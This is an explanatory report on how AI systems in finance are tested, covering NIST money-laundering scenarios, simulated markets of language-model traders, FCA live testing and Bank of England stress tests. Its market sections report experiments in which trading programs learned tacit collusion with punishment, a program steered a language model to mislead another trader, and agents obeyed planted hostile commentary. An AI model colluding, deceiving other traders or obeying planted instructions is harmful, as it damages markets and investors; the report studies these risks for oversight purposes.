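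Missed crimes are an even bigger problem, because there is no report for anyone to respond to. Suppose an AI system reviews 1,000 alerts and dismisses 900 of them, including 9 cases of real money laundering. If the bank rechecks 90 of the dismissed alerts at random, it should expect to find about one of the nine cases, and it has a nearly 40% chance of finding none. Monitoring after release therefore works poorly unless the bank rechecks many of the dismissed alerts.

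Scenario tests can help because the tester knows the right answers. She can plant nine cases of money laundering among 900 innocent files and count how many the system misses. This gives the bank quick feedback that ordinary use doesn't, but only about laundering methods the tester already knows.

### What it means that a language model wrote the drafts

A small team used a language model to turn a handful of interviews into 107 scenarios with the same structure. Specialists would have needed far longer to write them, and their descriptions would probably have varied in detail, a weakness the researchers criticise in the ISO collection. People reviewed the work at every stage, so few of the scenarios are likely to be nonsense.

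The bigger risk is that the scenarios leave out something important. A reviewer who reads 18 plausible SAR scenarios can easily reject a bad one, but she may not notice that one is missing. The model presumably drew on public writing about banking, which leaves out much of what investigators learn on the job. Several specialists described more specific scenarios in their interviews without being asked. But the paper's listed inputs for the first stage include only the impacts they mentioned, not these scenarios, so some of the best material may never have reached the model.

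The number 107 shouldn't be taken as a measure of coverage. One scenario on "code completion" is described as "Enhancing developer productivity with AI tools", which would fit almost any of the 21 scenarios in its group. Two others concern insider threats, one under cyber defence and one under financial crime. In another, AI uses feedback from law enforcement to improve SARs, although the paper's discussion suggests that useful feedback is scarce.

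The risks have a similar weakness. The model generated them with a single NIST document as the main guide, and the researchers accept that this may limit coverage. They had even less guidance for benefits, because they know of no comprehensive list to check against.

A Claude model later tested on these scenarios might also have an advantage, because another Claude model wrote them. The advantage is probably small, since a scenario describes a situation and doesn't contain the answers. It would matter more if the same model also wrote the case files and graded the results.

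The researchers could have looked for what the drafts missed by having bank investigators write their own SAR scenarios without seeing the model's and comparing the two lists, but they didn't. They did ask more finance specialists to review the finished scenarios, with help from the US Treasury, but the paper doesn't report what those specialists thought or changed. The researchers expect that better models might make some of the checks between stages unnecessary, though they want specialists involved at the beginning and the end. Keeping specialists involved seems right, because a newer model may write better descriptions but still lack information about what happened at a particular bank last year.

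### The scenario library and later use

Choong and Greene intend to publish NIST's scenario library but hold back some scenarios for the agency's future evaluations. They don't say why, but presumably, like MLCommons with AILuminate, they want to stop developers from training models on the tests. NIST keeps test data secret for this reason in a separate programme, its AI Technology Evaluation. NIST also warns in its TEVV-Athlon draft that a system tuned to a particular benchmark may not do as well in the real world, according to the consultant Larry Marks (2026) in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*.

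The details of scenario tests need more protection than the titles. A developer who knows that banks will test SAR narratives can train a model to write better ones, which is what the banks want. But if the developer has seen the furniture shop's file, they can train the model to ignore that one false note, and the test will no longer show whether it can spot others. The titles and descriptions of all 107 scenarios are already public, so only unpublished narratives and case files, or new scenarios, could be kept secret.

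Choong and colleagues have started a second round of interviews with more finance specialists about red-teaming. Early analysis suggests that the worksheet's elements fit the way the specialists' organisations approach evaluation. The team plans to repeat the method in other sectors, such as cybersecurity and manufacturing. In September 2026, NIST published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which outlines the components of an evaluation in the style of the pilot. As of December 2026, no published evaluation appears to have used the 107 scenarios, so it is unknown whether they would expose faults that a general-purpose benchmark misses.

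## Simulated markets that test how AI traders behave together

Trading systems affect each other, so a bank learns less from testing one on its own than from testing a system that writes suspicious activity reports, where one report has little effect on the next. When one firm's trading system sells, the price falls a little, and every other firm's system reacts to the new price. Herding, in which many market participants make the same trade at the same time, can therefore cause a crash even when each decision is reasonable on its own. Central banks and researchers have begun to look for herding by filling simulated markets with AI agents. Most of these experiments examine whether a market would stay stable with many AI agents in it, more than whether any one agent trades well.

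### Why a test of one trader misses herding

Suppose 100 firms each run a trading agent, and each agent sells with probability 0.5 on a volatile day. An evaluator who tests one agent on many such days will see it sell about half the time, which may be sensible. If the agents decide independently, the number that sell on any such day averages 50, with a standard deviation of 5. At least 70 will sell on about one such day in 25,000.

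Now suppose that any two agents' decisions have a correlation of 0.3, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they always make the same choice. Each agent still sells half the time and the average is still 50, but the standard deviation rises to about 27.7. It is the square root of the variance, which is

Np(1−p)[1 + (N−1)r]

where *N* is the number of agents, *p* is the probability that each one sells and *r* is the correlation between each pair. In the example, Np(1−p) is 25, and its square root is the 5 from the independent case. The bracket is 1 + 99 × 0.3, or 30.7. It is so large because each agent can move together with 99 others, so even a modest correlation adds up.

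A correlation of 0.3 can arise if a rumour reaches all the agents on 30% of days, making them all sell on half of those days and all hold on the other half. On the remaining days they decide independently. All 100 agents then sell together on about 15% of days. Each agent still gets exactly the same score as before when tested alone, because correlation is measured between pairs of agents.

Adding more firms wouldn't reduce the swings much if their agents' decisions are correlated. Going from 100 to 1,000 agents cuts the standard deviation of the share that sells from 5 percentage points to 1.6 if the agents are independent, but only from 27.7 to 27.4 if their correlation is 0.3. Dividing *N* by the bracket gives the number of independent agents that would produce the same swings, which is just over three for the 100 correlated agents. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a similar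 estimate for AI forecasters in a prediction market, where ten were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. By the formula above, that would require a correlation of nearly 0.7.

The arithmetic leaves out how the market responds. A falling price may trigger other agents' stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once the price drops to a set level. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of research on language-model traders, describes such simultaneous selling as a plausible risk. But a falling price may also attract buyers who think the asset is cheap, and a tester needs a simulator to find out which effect is stronger.

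### Project Logos

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, is building a simulated market with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. BIS announced the work on 4 June 2026 in *Project Logos*. Language-model agents will act as portfolio managers, and the central banks will watch how they interpret information, divide money among investments and respond to constraints over time. BIS is concerned that firms relying on the same few models may start to make the same decisions.

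For comparison, the simulator will also contain portfolio managers that follow fixed rules, because funds can herd without any AI. If fifty funds all follow a rule to sell shares when prices become too volatile, they will sell together. If the simulator contained only language models, researchers might blame AI for a sell-off that simple rules would have caused anyway.

BIS also wants to identify what causes correlated behaviour, examine whether it amplifies shocks under stress, and explore interventions. To find the causes, researchers could give one model many different prompts, then give many models the same prompt, and see which group trades more alike. The cause matters to supervisors because firms can fix shared prompts themselves, but no single firm can fix the problem if all leading models reason alike.

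The planned output of Logos is a proof of concept and a report, with observations on the agents' behaviour and ways to measure it. BIS lists the project as ongoing and does not appear to have published any results as of December 2026. Because the agents manage portfolios, the project will presumably show more about funds leaving an investment over days or weeks than about a crash that takes minutes.

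### Experiments with simulated traders

Researchers have already run smaller markets of this kind. *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) describes an open-source simulated stock market where language models trade shares that pay dividends. The market has an order book, a list of outstanding offers to buy and sell. The models trade in rounds because they are too slow to trade continuously, and the software shuffles their orders in each round so that no agent always goes first.

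A prompt gives each agent its role. A value investor, for instance, compares the price with what the share is worth, while a momentum trader follows the recent trend. One agent, a speculator who tries to profit from market inefficiencies, divided the expected dividend of $1.40 by the interest rate of 5% and valued the share at $28. Since the price was $29, it offered to sell 1,000 shares at $29.50.

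The agents stuck to their assigned strategies even when they lost money. Depending on the mix of strategies, prices moved towards the share's true value, formed bubbles or reacted too weakly to news. This partly eases concerns about herding, because two firms using the same model may trade differently if their prompts differ. But a hundred copies of that speculator would probably all arrive at $28 and try to sell at once. The paper dates from April 2025, so it tested models that leading laboratories have since replaced several times.

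In TwinMarket, a simulation with up to 1,000 agents, optimistic beliefs spread and became self-fulfilling, which produced bubbles. Laboratory markets with GPT agents also produced bubble-like swings. But several groups, including Henning and colleagues (2025), found language-model agents more rational than people. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) also reports that in StockAgent, another simulation, the choice of model could affect the whole market.

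In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Federal Reserve researchers Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated classic experiments on investors' herd behaviour with language models in place of people. Economists in this field use "herding" in a narrower sense, to mean ignoring your own information in order to follow others. For example, a participant is herding if she has a private hint that a share is worth buying but sells because the three people before her sold. The AI agents herded less than human participants had, and relied mostly on their own information.

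This is encouraging, but the draft is preliminary, and the models' training data may have included descriptions of the classic experiments. More importantly, agents that never copy each other can still all sell at once. Participants in the classic experiments receive different hints, but a hundred agents with the same model and the same news feed have very little private information, so their independent analyses may reach the same answer.

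In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) measured how similarly models trade when they can't see each other's decisions. They gave seven models 64 scenarios that varied the gap between an asset's price and its value, the recent trend, the volatility and analysts' views. Any competent trader should buy an underpriced asset, so the researchers subtracted the part of each model's trading that the gap explained, then checked whether the rest was correlated across models.

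The remainders were correlated across models, more strongly for pairs of more capable models. The researchers estimated that the remainder had a variance of 0.021 for a single model, and that averaging over any number of models could not bring it below 0.010. The ratio of these figures implies an average correlation of almost 0.5. They used the formula from the 100-agent example, but divided by *N*² because they wanted the variance of the average trade, not the total. Whether two models came from the same company made no clear difference, so requiring firms to use different vendors might achieve less than a regulator hoped.

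I would not read too much into the exact figures.

The 21 pairs come from only seven models, so they overlap and provide less evidence than 21 independent comparisons would. The researchers also averaged five answers per scenario, which reduces random variation and probably makes the models look more alike than their individual trades would. Some of the similarity may also reflect good judgement, for instance if several models react sensibly to the same trend.

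### When every trader reads the same bad news

Ross and colleagues then put three models, one at a time, into a simulated market for a single asset. The asset's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 about a third of the way through and fell to 90 after another third. The other participants were a market maker, which was always ready to buy and sell, and "noise traders", which placed random orders. As AI agents replaced the noise traders, the price followed the true value more closely. The agents' agreement helped here because they were all correcting the same mispricing.

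In the next experiment, every agent received eight pieces of market commentary each round. When the commentary was generic and mixed, the agents still traded in the right direction. In the hostile version, all eight pieces claimed that the displayed value was 25–30% too high and told the agents to trade on a lower estimate. An agent that believed this when the true value jumped to 120 would think the asset was worth less than 100 and would sell instead of buying.

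The table gives results for markets in which AI agents had replaced all the noise traders.

| Model | Remaining pricing error, no commentary | Orders in the right direction, hostile commentary |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 1.33 | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.69 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.10 | 42% |

With hostile commentary, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times the baseline. The error grew with the number of AI agents, so the same agents that had steadied the market now pushed prices away from the true value.

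The strongest of the three models did worst, which fits the paper's title, but three models are too few to establish a trend. Volatility also rose less sharply for Sonnet than for the other two. The experiment is close to a worst case, since every agent was a copy of the same model, read the same false story and was told to act on it. Lopez-Lira had already found that language models follow trading instructions even at a loss. A fairer test would give the agents conflicting sources and see whether they could work out which to trust. Still, real rumours reach many traders at once, and testing a single agent with accurate data would not have revealed this failure.

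### Agents that manage cash

A BIS working paper, *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, tested ChatGPT's reasoning model on managing a bank's cash in simulated situations. Large payments between banks often go through a system that settles each one immediately and in full, so a bank needs enough cash throughout the day. The simulations included sudden cash shortages and competing payments. Finextra reports that the model could replicate key cash-management tasks without specialised training.

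Suppose a bank has $10 million and two payments waiting, of $6 million and $7 million. It can't make both, so a careful agent might send the urgent one and hold the other until more money arrives. This is prudent for one bank, but if every bank's agent waits for the others to pay first, payments stop. Testing one agent can show whether it sets sensible priorities, but testing for this system-wide failure would need many agents whose payments depend on each other.

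Customers' own agents could cause problems in the same way. Evident's *Bank Full Monty* describes consumer agents told to find the best savings rate or to leave at the first sign of trouble. If thousands of them read the same rumour, they could withdraw deposits at the same time, perhaps while the bank's staff were asleep.

### Collusion and disappearing buyers

Trading agents might also learn to collude, holding back from competition so that they all profit at other people's expense. Lopez-Lira describes work by Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2024), whose trading programs learned by trial and error to keep their profits above the competitive level without any explicit agreement. In some cases, the programs used a price trigger. They traded gently while prices looked normal, but if the price moved as though one of them had stopped holding back, they all traded aggressively for a while. This lowered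 everyone's profits, which gave each program a reason to keep holding back. In other cases, the programs learned from biased experience that aggressive trading was unprofitable.

Tested alone, such a program would place small, cautious orders and appear well behaved. To detect collusion, a tester has to run several programs together for many rounds and compare their profits with what competition would allow. Making one program suddenly trade aggressively would also help, by showing whether the others punish it.

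It's not clear how far this applies to language models. Dou and colleagues' programs learned from profit, whereas Lopez-Lira's agents followed their prompts whether or not that was profitable. But trading firms want profit, so they will presumably prompt or train their models to seek it. The two techniques can also be combined. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes an experiment in which a profit-seeking program controlled a language model that posted on a simulated social network. The program learned to mislead another trader that followed the network's sentiment, and raised its own profit by about 50%.

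Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the whole financial system, warned about such behaviour in May 2024. His speech *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024) discussed how firms' use of AI could threaten financial stability. He wanted firms to test trading agents in simulations with many other agents, according to Pound Sterling Live's *Unstoppable in a Crisis*. He also feared that neural networks could learn the value of amplifying an external shock, according to Regulation Tomorrow's summary of the speech (2024).

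In October 2025, Hall told Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time (Les Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In his speech "Principals and Agents" on 11 November 2026, he warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the provision of liquidity (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). The committee's November assessment also considered agents at different institutions reacting to similar information (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026). The November warnings are about what could happen and include no reports of collusion among AI agents in a real market.

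Liquidity is the ability to trade quickly without moving the price much, and it depends on market makers. An AI market maker that stops trading when prices become volatile may protect its own firm, but if all market makers stop, sellers will have nobody to sell to. Ross and colleagues' simulation can't test this because its market maker never leaves and always keeps the same 0.5% gap between its buying and selling prices. To test it, a simulator would need market makers that can lose money, widen that gap or withdraw.

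### Stopping the whole market

In her speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, asked whether markets with AI agents need new safeguards. She suggested something like a market-wide circuit breaker or kill switch that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She also asked whether firms could build public policy goals into their agents' objectives. She raised both as ideas to explore and did not say what should trigger a halt.

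A halt gives people time to find out what is happening. In the simulation with hostile commentary, they could use that time to expose the false story. But the agents would probably start selling again if they read the same commentary after trading resumed. Agents that expected a halt might rush to sell before it began, which could cause the fall the halt was meant to prevent. A halt would also keep a pension fund from selling if it needed cash that afternoon.

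Simulators suit this question because researchers can run the same shock with and without a trading halt. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* takes decisions that language models made in tests, feeds them into a simulated market and looks for the number of agents at which correlated decisions cause a crash. It then tests controls that market rules require. None of the academic trading systems it rated had implemented any of these controls, but those systems are research designs, so this is weak evidence about the controls at actual trading firms.

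Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, proposes dividing markets into segments to keep a human fallback. He reasons that AI agents may learn how people think, while people can't reliably predict the agents. If he is right, a trading halt that relies on human traders to restore order will work only while enough of them are still in business.

### From a simulated market to a real one

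Researchers usually write the agents' prompts themselves, and those prompts may cause some of the herding in a simulation. If all the agents receive the same instruction to "protect capital", they will probably sell together, whereas real firms might give very different instructions. A careful tester would vary the wording and report how much the result changes. But firms have good reason to keep their prompts secret, so it would be hard to know how much variety is realistic.

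Models may also remember the market history used to test them. *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026) ran year-long simulations with US share prices from 2024. A model whose training data includes later news may know which companies did well that year. It could then appear to be a skilled investor, and several models with the same memories could appear to be herding. Tests can avoid this by using invented assets, such as the one in Ross and colleagues' market, or prices from after the models' training ended.

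Most of these markets also lack human traders. In the misled market, a patient investor who saw an asset worth 120 selling for 90 would buy it and slow the fall, but the noise traders couldn't respond this way because they traded at random. Real people might also panic and make the fall worse. Language models are not yet a reliable substitute for human traders. In the simulations with 2024 share prices, the agents' switches between trading styles only partly matched what theories of investor behaviour predict.

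Even with realistic traders, the size of a simulated crash depends on settings that the researchers choose. Suppose 80 of 100 agents each sell one share and the other 20 each buy one. Ross and colleagues' simulator divides the net 60 sales by the 100 agents and multiplies the result by a price-impact setting. The price falls by 60 cents if the setting is 1 and by $6 if it is 10. Simulations are therefore more convincing when they compare two designs under the same settings than when they predict how far prices would drop.

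Calibration means adjusting such settings until the simulator matches real events. *Interpreting the Interpreter* (Collodel, 2025) is a possible starting point. In that study, 30 simulated traders with different biases and attitudes to risk read the European Central Bank's press conferences and forecast interest rates. The spread of their forecasts served as a measure of market uncertainty. The study used 283 conferences, which gives researchers plenty of actual market reactions to compare with the simulated ones, although a model may also have memorized some of the actual reactions.

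Simulations of herding among AI agents have hardly any real-world data to calibrate against. Breeden says trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, and the human traders quoted in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) don't expect to lose their jobs to it soon. Evident agrees that agents aren't yet trading autonomously at scale, but 40 of the 50 banks it tracks use OpenAI's technology for at least one AI application. Many of those applications may have nothing to do with trading, so the figure is evidence of shared dependence on a supplier, not of correlated trades.

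Economists could apply existing measures of herding once AI agents trade. One compares the share of investors buying a stock with the share expected if they decided independently. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found no study that had applied such measures to live trading by AI agents, and none that recorded coordination between different firms' agents in a live market. To check a simulator's predictions, a supervisor would need records from many firms showing what each agent traded and when, and preferably which model it used.

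## How British financial regulators test AI and prepare for AI shocks

British financial regulators also test AI outside simulated markets. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how financial firms treat their customers, helps companies try out AI services on real people. The Bank of England examines whether the financial sector could keep working through a severe shock, including one involving AI. Banks need to prepare for both kinds of test, because a debt-advice chatbot that gives excellent advice could still stop working, along with the bank's other services, if a cloud supplier fails.

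### Live tests with real customers

The FCA's AI Live Testing programme examines AI services inside individual firms. The FCA proposed it in April 2025 and received 67 responses (*FS25/5*, 2025). Seven firms joined that autumn: Gain Credit, Homeprotect, Monzo, NatWest, Santander, Scottish Widows and Snorkl. The FCA said at the time that many of their applications were for retail customers, including help with debts, financial advice and complaints handling.

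The FCA (2026) then chose eight firms for a second group, which began testing in April 2026. They are Aereve, Barclays, Coadjute, Experian, GoCardless, Palindrome, UBS and Scottish Widows, which was also in the first group. Their uses of AI include detecting money laundering, explaining credit scores to consumers and letting AI agents make payments.

Applicants to the FCA's AI Live Testing need a product that is almost ready to launch. The *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference* call for a working prototype, plans to deploy it within a few months, some completed tests and a list of the product's risks. Ed Towers, who heads the FCA's data science unit, wants to help firms escape "POC paralysis", in which they run one proof of concept after another without launching anything.

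The FCA is not testing foundation models, the large general-purpose models that many services use, though firms often ask whether it is. Towers (2026), in *AI Live Testing*, argues that the risks and benefits of a use case can be understood only in the setting where a firm uses it. The FCA therefore looks at the model together with its inputs and outputs, the controls on them, the people who supervise the model and the firm's evaluation methods.

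The work has three phases. Suppose a lender has built an assistant that helps customers who are behind on their repayments. In the first phase, "discovery", the lender, the FCA and Advai (a London company that specialises in testing AI) discuss what the assistant is for, how it works and what could go wrong. One risk is that the assistant agrees a repayment plan the customer can't afford.

In the second phase, the FCA and Advai assess whether the lender's tests, safeguards and monitoring address those risks. If the lender measured only how quickly the assistant closes a case, it would miss the unaffordable plans. A much better measure would be whether customers were still keeping up their payments three months later. In the third phase, the lender runs the assistant with real customers and monitors it against the agreed risks and measures. The participants then evaluate the findings together.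 Each group's live testing takes about six months.

The FCA offers technical help and advice on how its rules apply, and it may waive or modify a rule. It doesn't audit or certify the system, and the terms set no acceptance threshold, so a firm that completes the programme can't claim its AI has passed an official safety test.

Like NIST's field testers, real customers can reveal problems that nobody anticipated, but a trial of this length can miss rare or slow harms. If the assistant makes a serious error with one customer in 10,000, a trial with 5,000 customers has about a 61% chance of finding no such error. The harm from bad pension advice might take decades to show up. The firms are also volunteers with fairly mature products, so they probably aren't the ones whose AI most needs checking.

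The FCA has delayed publishing its evaluation of the programme from the end of 2026 to the first quarter of 2027, so it's too early to say whether live testing finds faults that the firms' own tests missed. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published in October, gives examples of good and poor practice that draw partly on the programme. The examples cover governance, operational resilience and the treatment of customers, especially vulnerable ones, according to a Latham & Watkins article in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026).

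### The dispute over "wait and see"

The House of Commons Treasury Committee, a group of MPs that scrutinises the Treasury and the financial regulators, had wanted more than voluntary trials. In a January 2026 report, it accused the regulators of taking a "wait and see" approach to AI and recommended that the Bank and the FCA conduct AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for "AI-driven market shocks". It also wanted practical guidance from the FCA by the end of the year, and the October examples were meant to help provide this.

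The committee's third demand was that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers as "critical third parties" by the end of 2026. These are companies whose failure could threaten the financial system even though they aren't financial firms. The regulators have had rules for overseeing them since late 2024, but the rules apply only to companies that the Treasury designates, and it had designated none. The committee said it was unclear why the Treasury had been so slow.

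In April, Breeden (2026) rejected the "wait and see" charge on the Bank's behalf in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. She pointed out that the Bank had included AI in its 2023 principles for managing the risks of banks' models. Since April 2025, its Financial Policy Committee had also been monitoring four areas: AI in banks' and insurers' main financial decisions, AI in markets, failures at AI suppliers, and cyberattacks. The Treasury expected to make its first designation decisions in 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026).

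Breeden agreed with the MPs that stress tests were valuable, and described the Bank's scenario analysis. Staff work out a range of plausible futures for AI investment and adoption, and how each could affect the economy and financial markets. In her letter, she mentions that AI could disappoint investors, which would hurt anyone who had lent money to build data centres, or succeed so well that it ruins software companies and hurts their lenders.

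The Bank plans to use this analysis in its wider stress tests. But scenario analysis on its own doesn't require banks to show what they would do in any of these scenarios, so it falls short of what the committee asked for. Much of the rest of the letter describes surveys, roundtables and working groups. These are a reasonable way to learn about a new technology, but MPs could fairly reply that they are also a form of waiting and seeing.

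The Bank's best argument was that financial firms weren't yet using advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole system, although Breeden warned that the risks could grow quickly. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey conducted with the FCA, provides some evidence on this. In October, 86% of firms were using AI, as reported by Jakubowski (2026), in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*. Far fewer gave AI agents much freedom, according to Business Quarter:

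| What the firm's AI agents do | Share of firms that completed the full survey |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people control | 80% |
| Take actions within defined restrictions | 46% |
| Operate with conditional autonomy | 22% |
| Operate with broad autonomy | 2% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a firm can have several agents with different amounts of freedom. For example, a bank might let one agent recommend blocking suspicious payments and let another block small ones by itself.

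Fewer than 10% of firms expected to let agents execute trades within the next year, according to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that cites the Financial Times. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't allow AI to make trading decisions on its own. This supports the Bank's view that a crash caused by AI traders was not an immediate danger. But only about 100 firms completed the full survey, and they described their own systems. The percentages also give every firm equal weight, although two small insurers with highly autonomous agents would matter much less than two of the largest banks.

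### Dependence on the same suppliers

The survey's findings on suppliers are less reassuring for the Bank. Outside companies provide 53% of the AI systems that firms consider most important, as *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) also reports. Three suppliers account for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms listed. If the three had equal shares, a failure at one would affect about 26% of all listed relationships.

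Sharing a supplier makes simultaneous failures far more likely. Suppose three banks use different suppliers, each of which fails on one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, all three banks lose service on the same day about once in a billion days, compared with once in 1,000 days if the banks share one supplier with the same failure rate. As with the correlated trading agents, testing each bank alone won't reveal the difference.

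Only 24% of firms said they thoroughly understood their third-party systems, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances, 凤凰网 reports. A small firm has little chance of persuading a large cloud company to open its systems for inspection. Regulators can demand information that a single customer can't, which is a good argument for the committee's position on critical third parties. Bailey (2026), the Bank's governor, told the committee in a letter on 9 July that he expected the Treasury to make its first designations within days.

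### How an operational stress test works

The Bank of England's Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST) is an operational stress test, which assesses whether firms can keep essential services going, or restore them in time, when their systems fail. The best-known bank stress tests instead check whether a bank has enough capital to survive heavy losses. CORST tests the firms and the sector, not an AI model. The Bank invites the most important institutions in rotation, and they take part voluntarily.

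The 2022 test shows how the method works, although it did not involve AI. The Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* describes the test's outline and findings. The figures and examples below are invented to add detail to the steps.

The Bank first chooses a severe but plausible scenario. In 2022 it was a disruption to data integrity in a UK retail payments scheme, and the participants were companies that provide or use the scheme. This is worse than a simple outage because the computers may still be running, but nobody can trust the records of who has paid whom.

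Next, the participants need to know which services matter most. Wage, rent and benefit payments clearly matter more than a chart of the customer's monthly spending, which can wait.

Each important service then needs an "impact tolerance", the most disruption that people and the economy can bear without unacceptable harm. It works like an acceptance threshold, but applies to a service rather than an AI system. For example, the tolerance for paying wages might be midnight on the day they are due.

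The participants then model what would happen and how they would respond. Suppose the records become unreliable at 9 a.m. on a Friday, and a bank is due to pay wages to 50,000 people by midnight. The bank estimates that it needs 30 hours to rebuild the records, so it would finish at 3 p.m. on Saturday, 15 hours late. It could send the wages by another route, but with bad records it might pay some people twice and others not at all. It could instead give customers temporary credit, so that they can buy food and pay rent while it repairs the data.

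Finally, the Bank looks for weaknesses the participants share and publishes the main themes. In 2022 it found that firms needed alternative ways to pay and ways to soften the effects of a disruption, such as providing credit. It also stressed coordination and communication across the industry. As a result, the Financial Policy Committee revised its own impact tolerance for payments and settlement.

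A later test, in 2024, covered wholesale services, which financial institutions provide to each other. It drew attention to the risk of firms disconnecting from one another. When one firm's systems are compromised, others may cut their links to it to protect themselves. If they all do so at once, payments can stop even between systems that still work.

These tests depend heavily on the firms' own estimates. The bank that expects to rebuild its records in 30 hours might need three days, and a modelling exercise may not reveal this. The Bank of England also has a security testing framework called CBEST, which uses intelligence about real attackers. Combining CBEST with CORST would help, since CBEST can probe a particular firm's defences while CORST examines the effects on everyone else.

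### What AI adds to the scenarios

Work on AI scenarios had begun before the MPs complained. The Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, which brings together the authorities and the financial industry, has an AI taskforce. It published two severe but plausible cyber scenarios in which attackers use new AI technologies, in a library dated October 2025. Firms can use the scenarios to test their preparations, but they don't measure how well the sector would cope.

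By July 2026, the Bank was more worried. Bailey wrote that frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, was likely to make attacks faster, more complex and easier to carry out on a large scale. A "severe but plausible" scenario therefore had to be more severe than before. Future tests would probably need to focus more on disruption at several firms at once and on failures that spread through shared technology. In the wages example, the other payment route might be down too, and the bank might have far less time to react.

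AI could also cause outages without any attacker. Bailey noted that Anthropic said it had used its Claude Mythos Preview model to find 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in open-source software by 22 May 2026. Firms have to fix such flaws to stay secure, but a rushed fix can break something else. If one software update in 1,000 causes an outage, a bank that goes from 50 updates a month to 500 will have an outage about every two months instead of every 20.

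Models had planned and carried out cyberattacks in test environments, but Bailey said this didn't show that they could reliably attack well-defended targets in the real world. The Financial Policy Committee used three indicative scenarios to consider whether attackers or defenders would gain more. That depends on how quickly firms fix their weaknesses, which abilities improve most and how soon criminals get access to the best models.

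The Bank was also considering whether to expect firms to have stronger recovery measures for their most critical services, such as rebuilding systems from scratch in an isolated environment or using a stand-in facility to provide a minimum service while the main system is down. A stress test could help decide whether such measures are worth the cost. If a stand-in could pay the 50,000 wages before midnight, the bank would meet its tolerance even if its own systems were still down.

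The 2026 CORST, which started in April, covers disruption at a cloud provider and other third parties. It addresses the dependence on suppliers that appears in the survey, though it doesn't test AI as such. The findings are due in summer 2027. In October 2026, the industry group also simulated disruption at a global cloud provider.

In its November *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Bank announced that the 2027 CORST would include a frontier AI scenario. It will examine how individual firms and the wider sector respond to AI-related disruption and restore services, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The Bank also scheduled a December exercise on how the authorities would coordinate during several incidents at once. Firms seem to share the concern, as 88% of respondents expect frontier AI's cyber capabilities to affect their risks moderately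 or highly within two years.

The committee will get an AI stress test, but if the 2027 test follows the same timetable as the 2026 one, its findings will not appear until summer 2028, about two and a half years after the MPs asked for a test. The Bank had some reason to wait, because a scenario written in January 2026 would have missed the jump in cyber capabilities that spring. But a scenario written in 2027 may be just as dated by the time the findings come out, so waiting for the technology to settle is a weak strategy. Shorter, more frequent exercises might suit AI better.

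The 2027 test also covers only part of the committee's request, because the MPs specifically mentioned market shocks and the CORST is about operational disruption. For markets, the Bank's tool is the system-wide exploratory scenario, which examines how banks, investors and other firms affect each other under stress. The current scenario concerns private markets and includes a fall in the value of AI companies. AI turmoil is an option for the next one, but no decision had been made as of October, according to Bloomberg's sources in Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026).

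A fall in AI companies' shares would show which investors had bet too heavily on the technology, but not what happens when AI agents do the selling. The Bank of England is still studying that through Project Logos.

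## Testing AI that helps run a power grid

A simulated power grid relies mostly on physics and not, like a simulated market, on guesses about how traders behave. Researchers have held competitions for AI on simulated grids since 2019, and several groups later began testing language models on grid work. All the tests in this section examine AI systems, not the energy sector's ability to withstand a shock.

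### Why grids keep capacity in reserve

Control room staff keep a grid's production equal to its consumption and the power on each line within its limit. *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (Serré, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2022) describes how staff do this at RTE, which runs France's transmission grid. They can change how lines connect at a substation, which reroutes power at little cost. They can also pay a power plant to produce more or less, or limit wind and solar output.

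The N-1 rule requires power grid operators to prepare for any single failure, because there may be no time to plan a response after a line fails.

Suppose three identical parallel lines, each rated at 100 MW, carry 240 MW to a city, or 80 MW each. If one fails, the other two must carry 120 MW each, which exceeds their rating. Automatic equipment may then disconnect them too, and the city would lose its supply. The safe limit is therefore 200 MW, the most that any two of the lines can carry. For *n* identical lines with a capacity of *C* each, the safe limit is (*n* − 1)*C*.

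Lines on a real grid aren't identical, so they take up different shares of the lost power. Engineers call a line's share the line outage distribution factor. Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues (2026), in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*, give the formula

new flow = old flow + *L* × flow on the lost line

where *L* is the factor. In the example *L* is 0.5, so the new flow is 80 + 0.5 × 80, or 120 MW. The factors come from a simplified model that ignores voltage, so a careful tester would confirm any close result with a full power-flow calculation.

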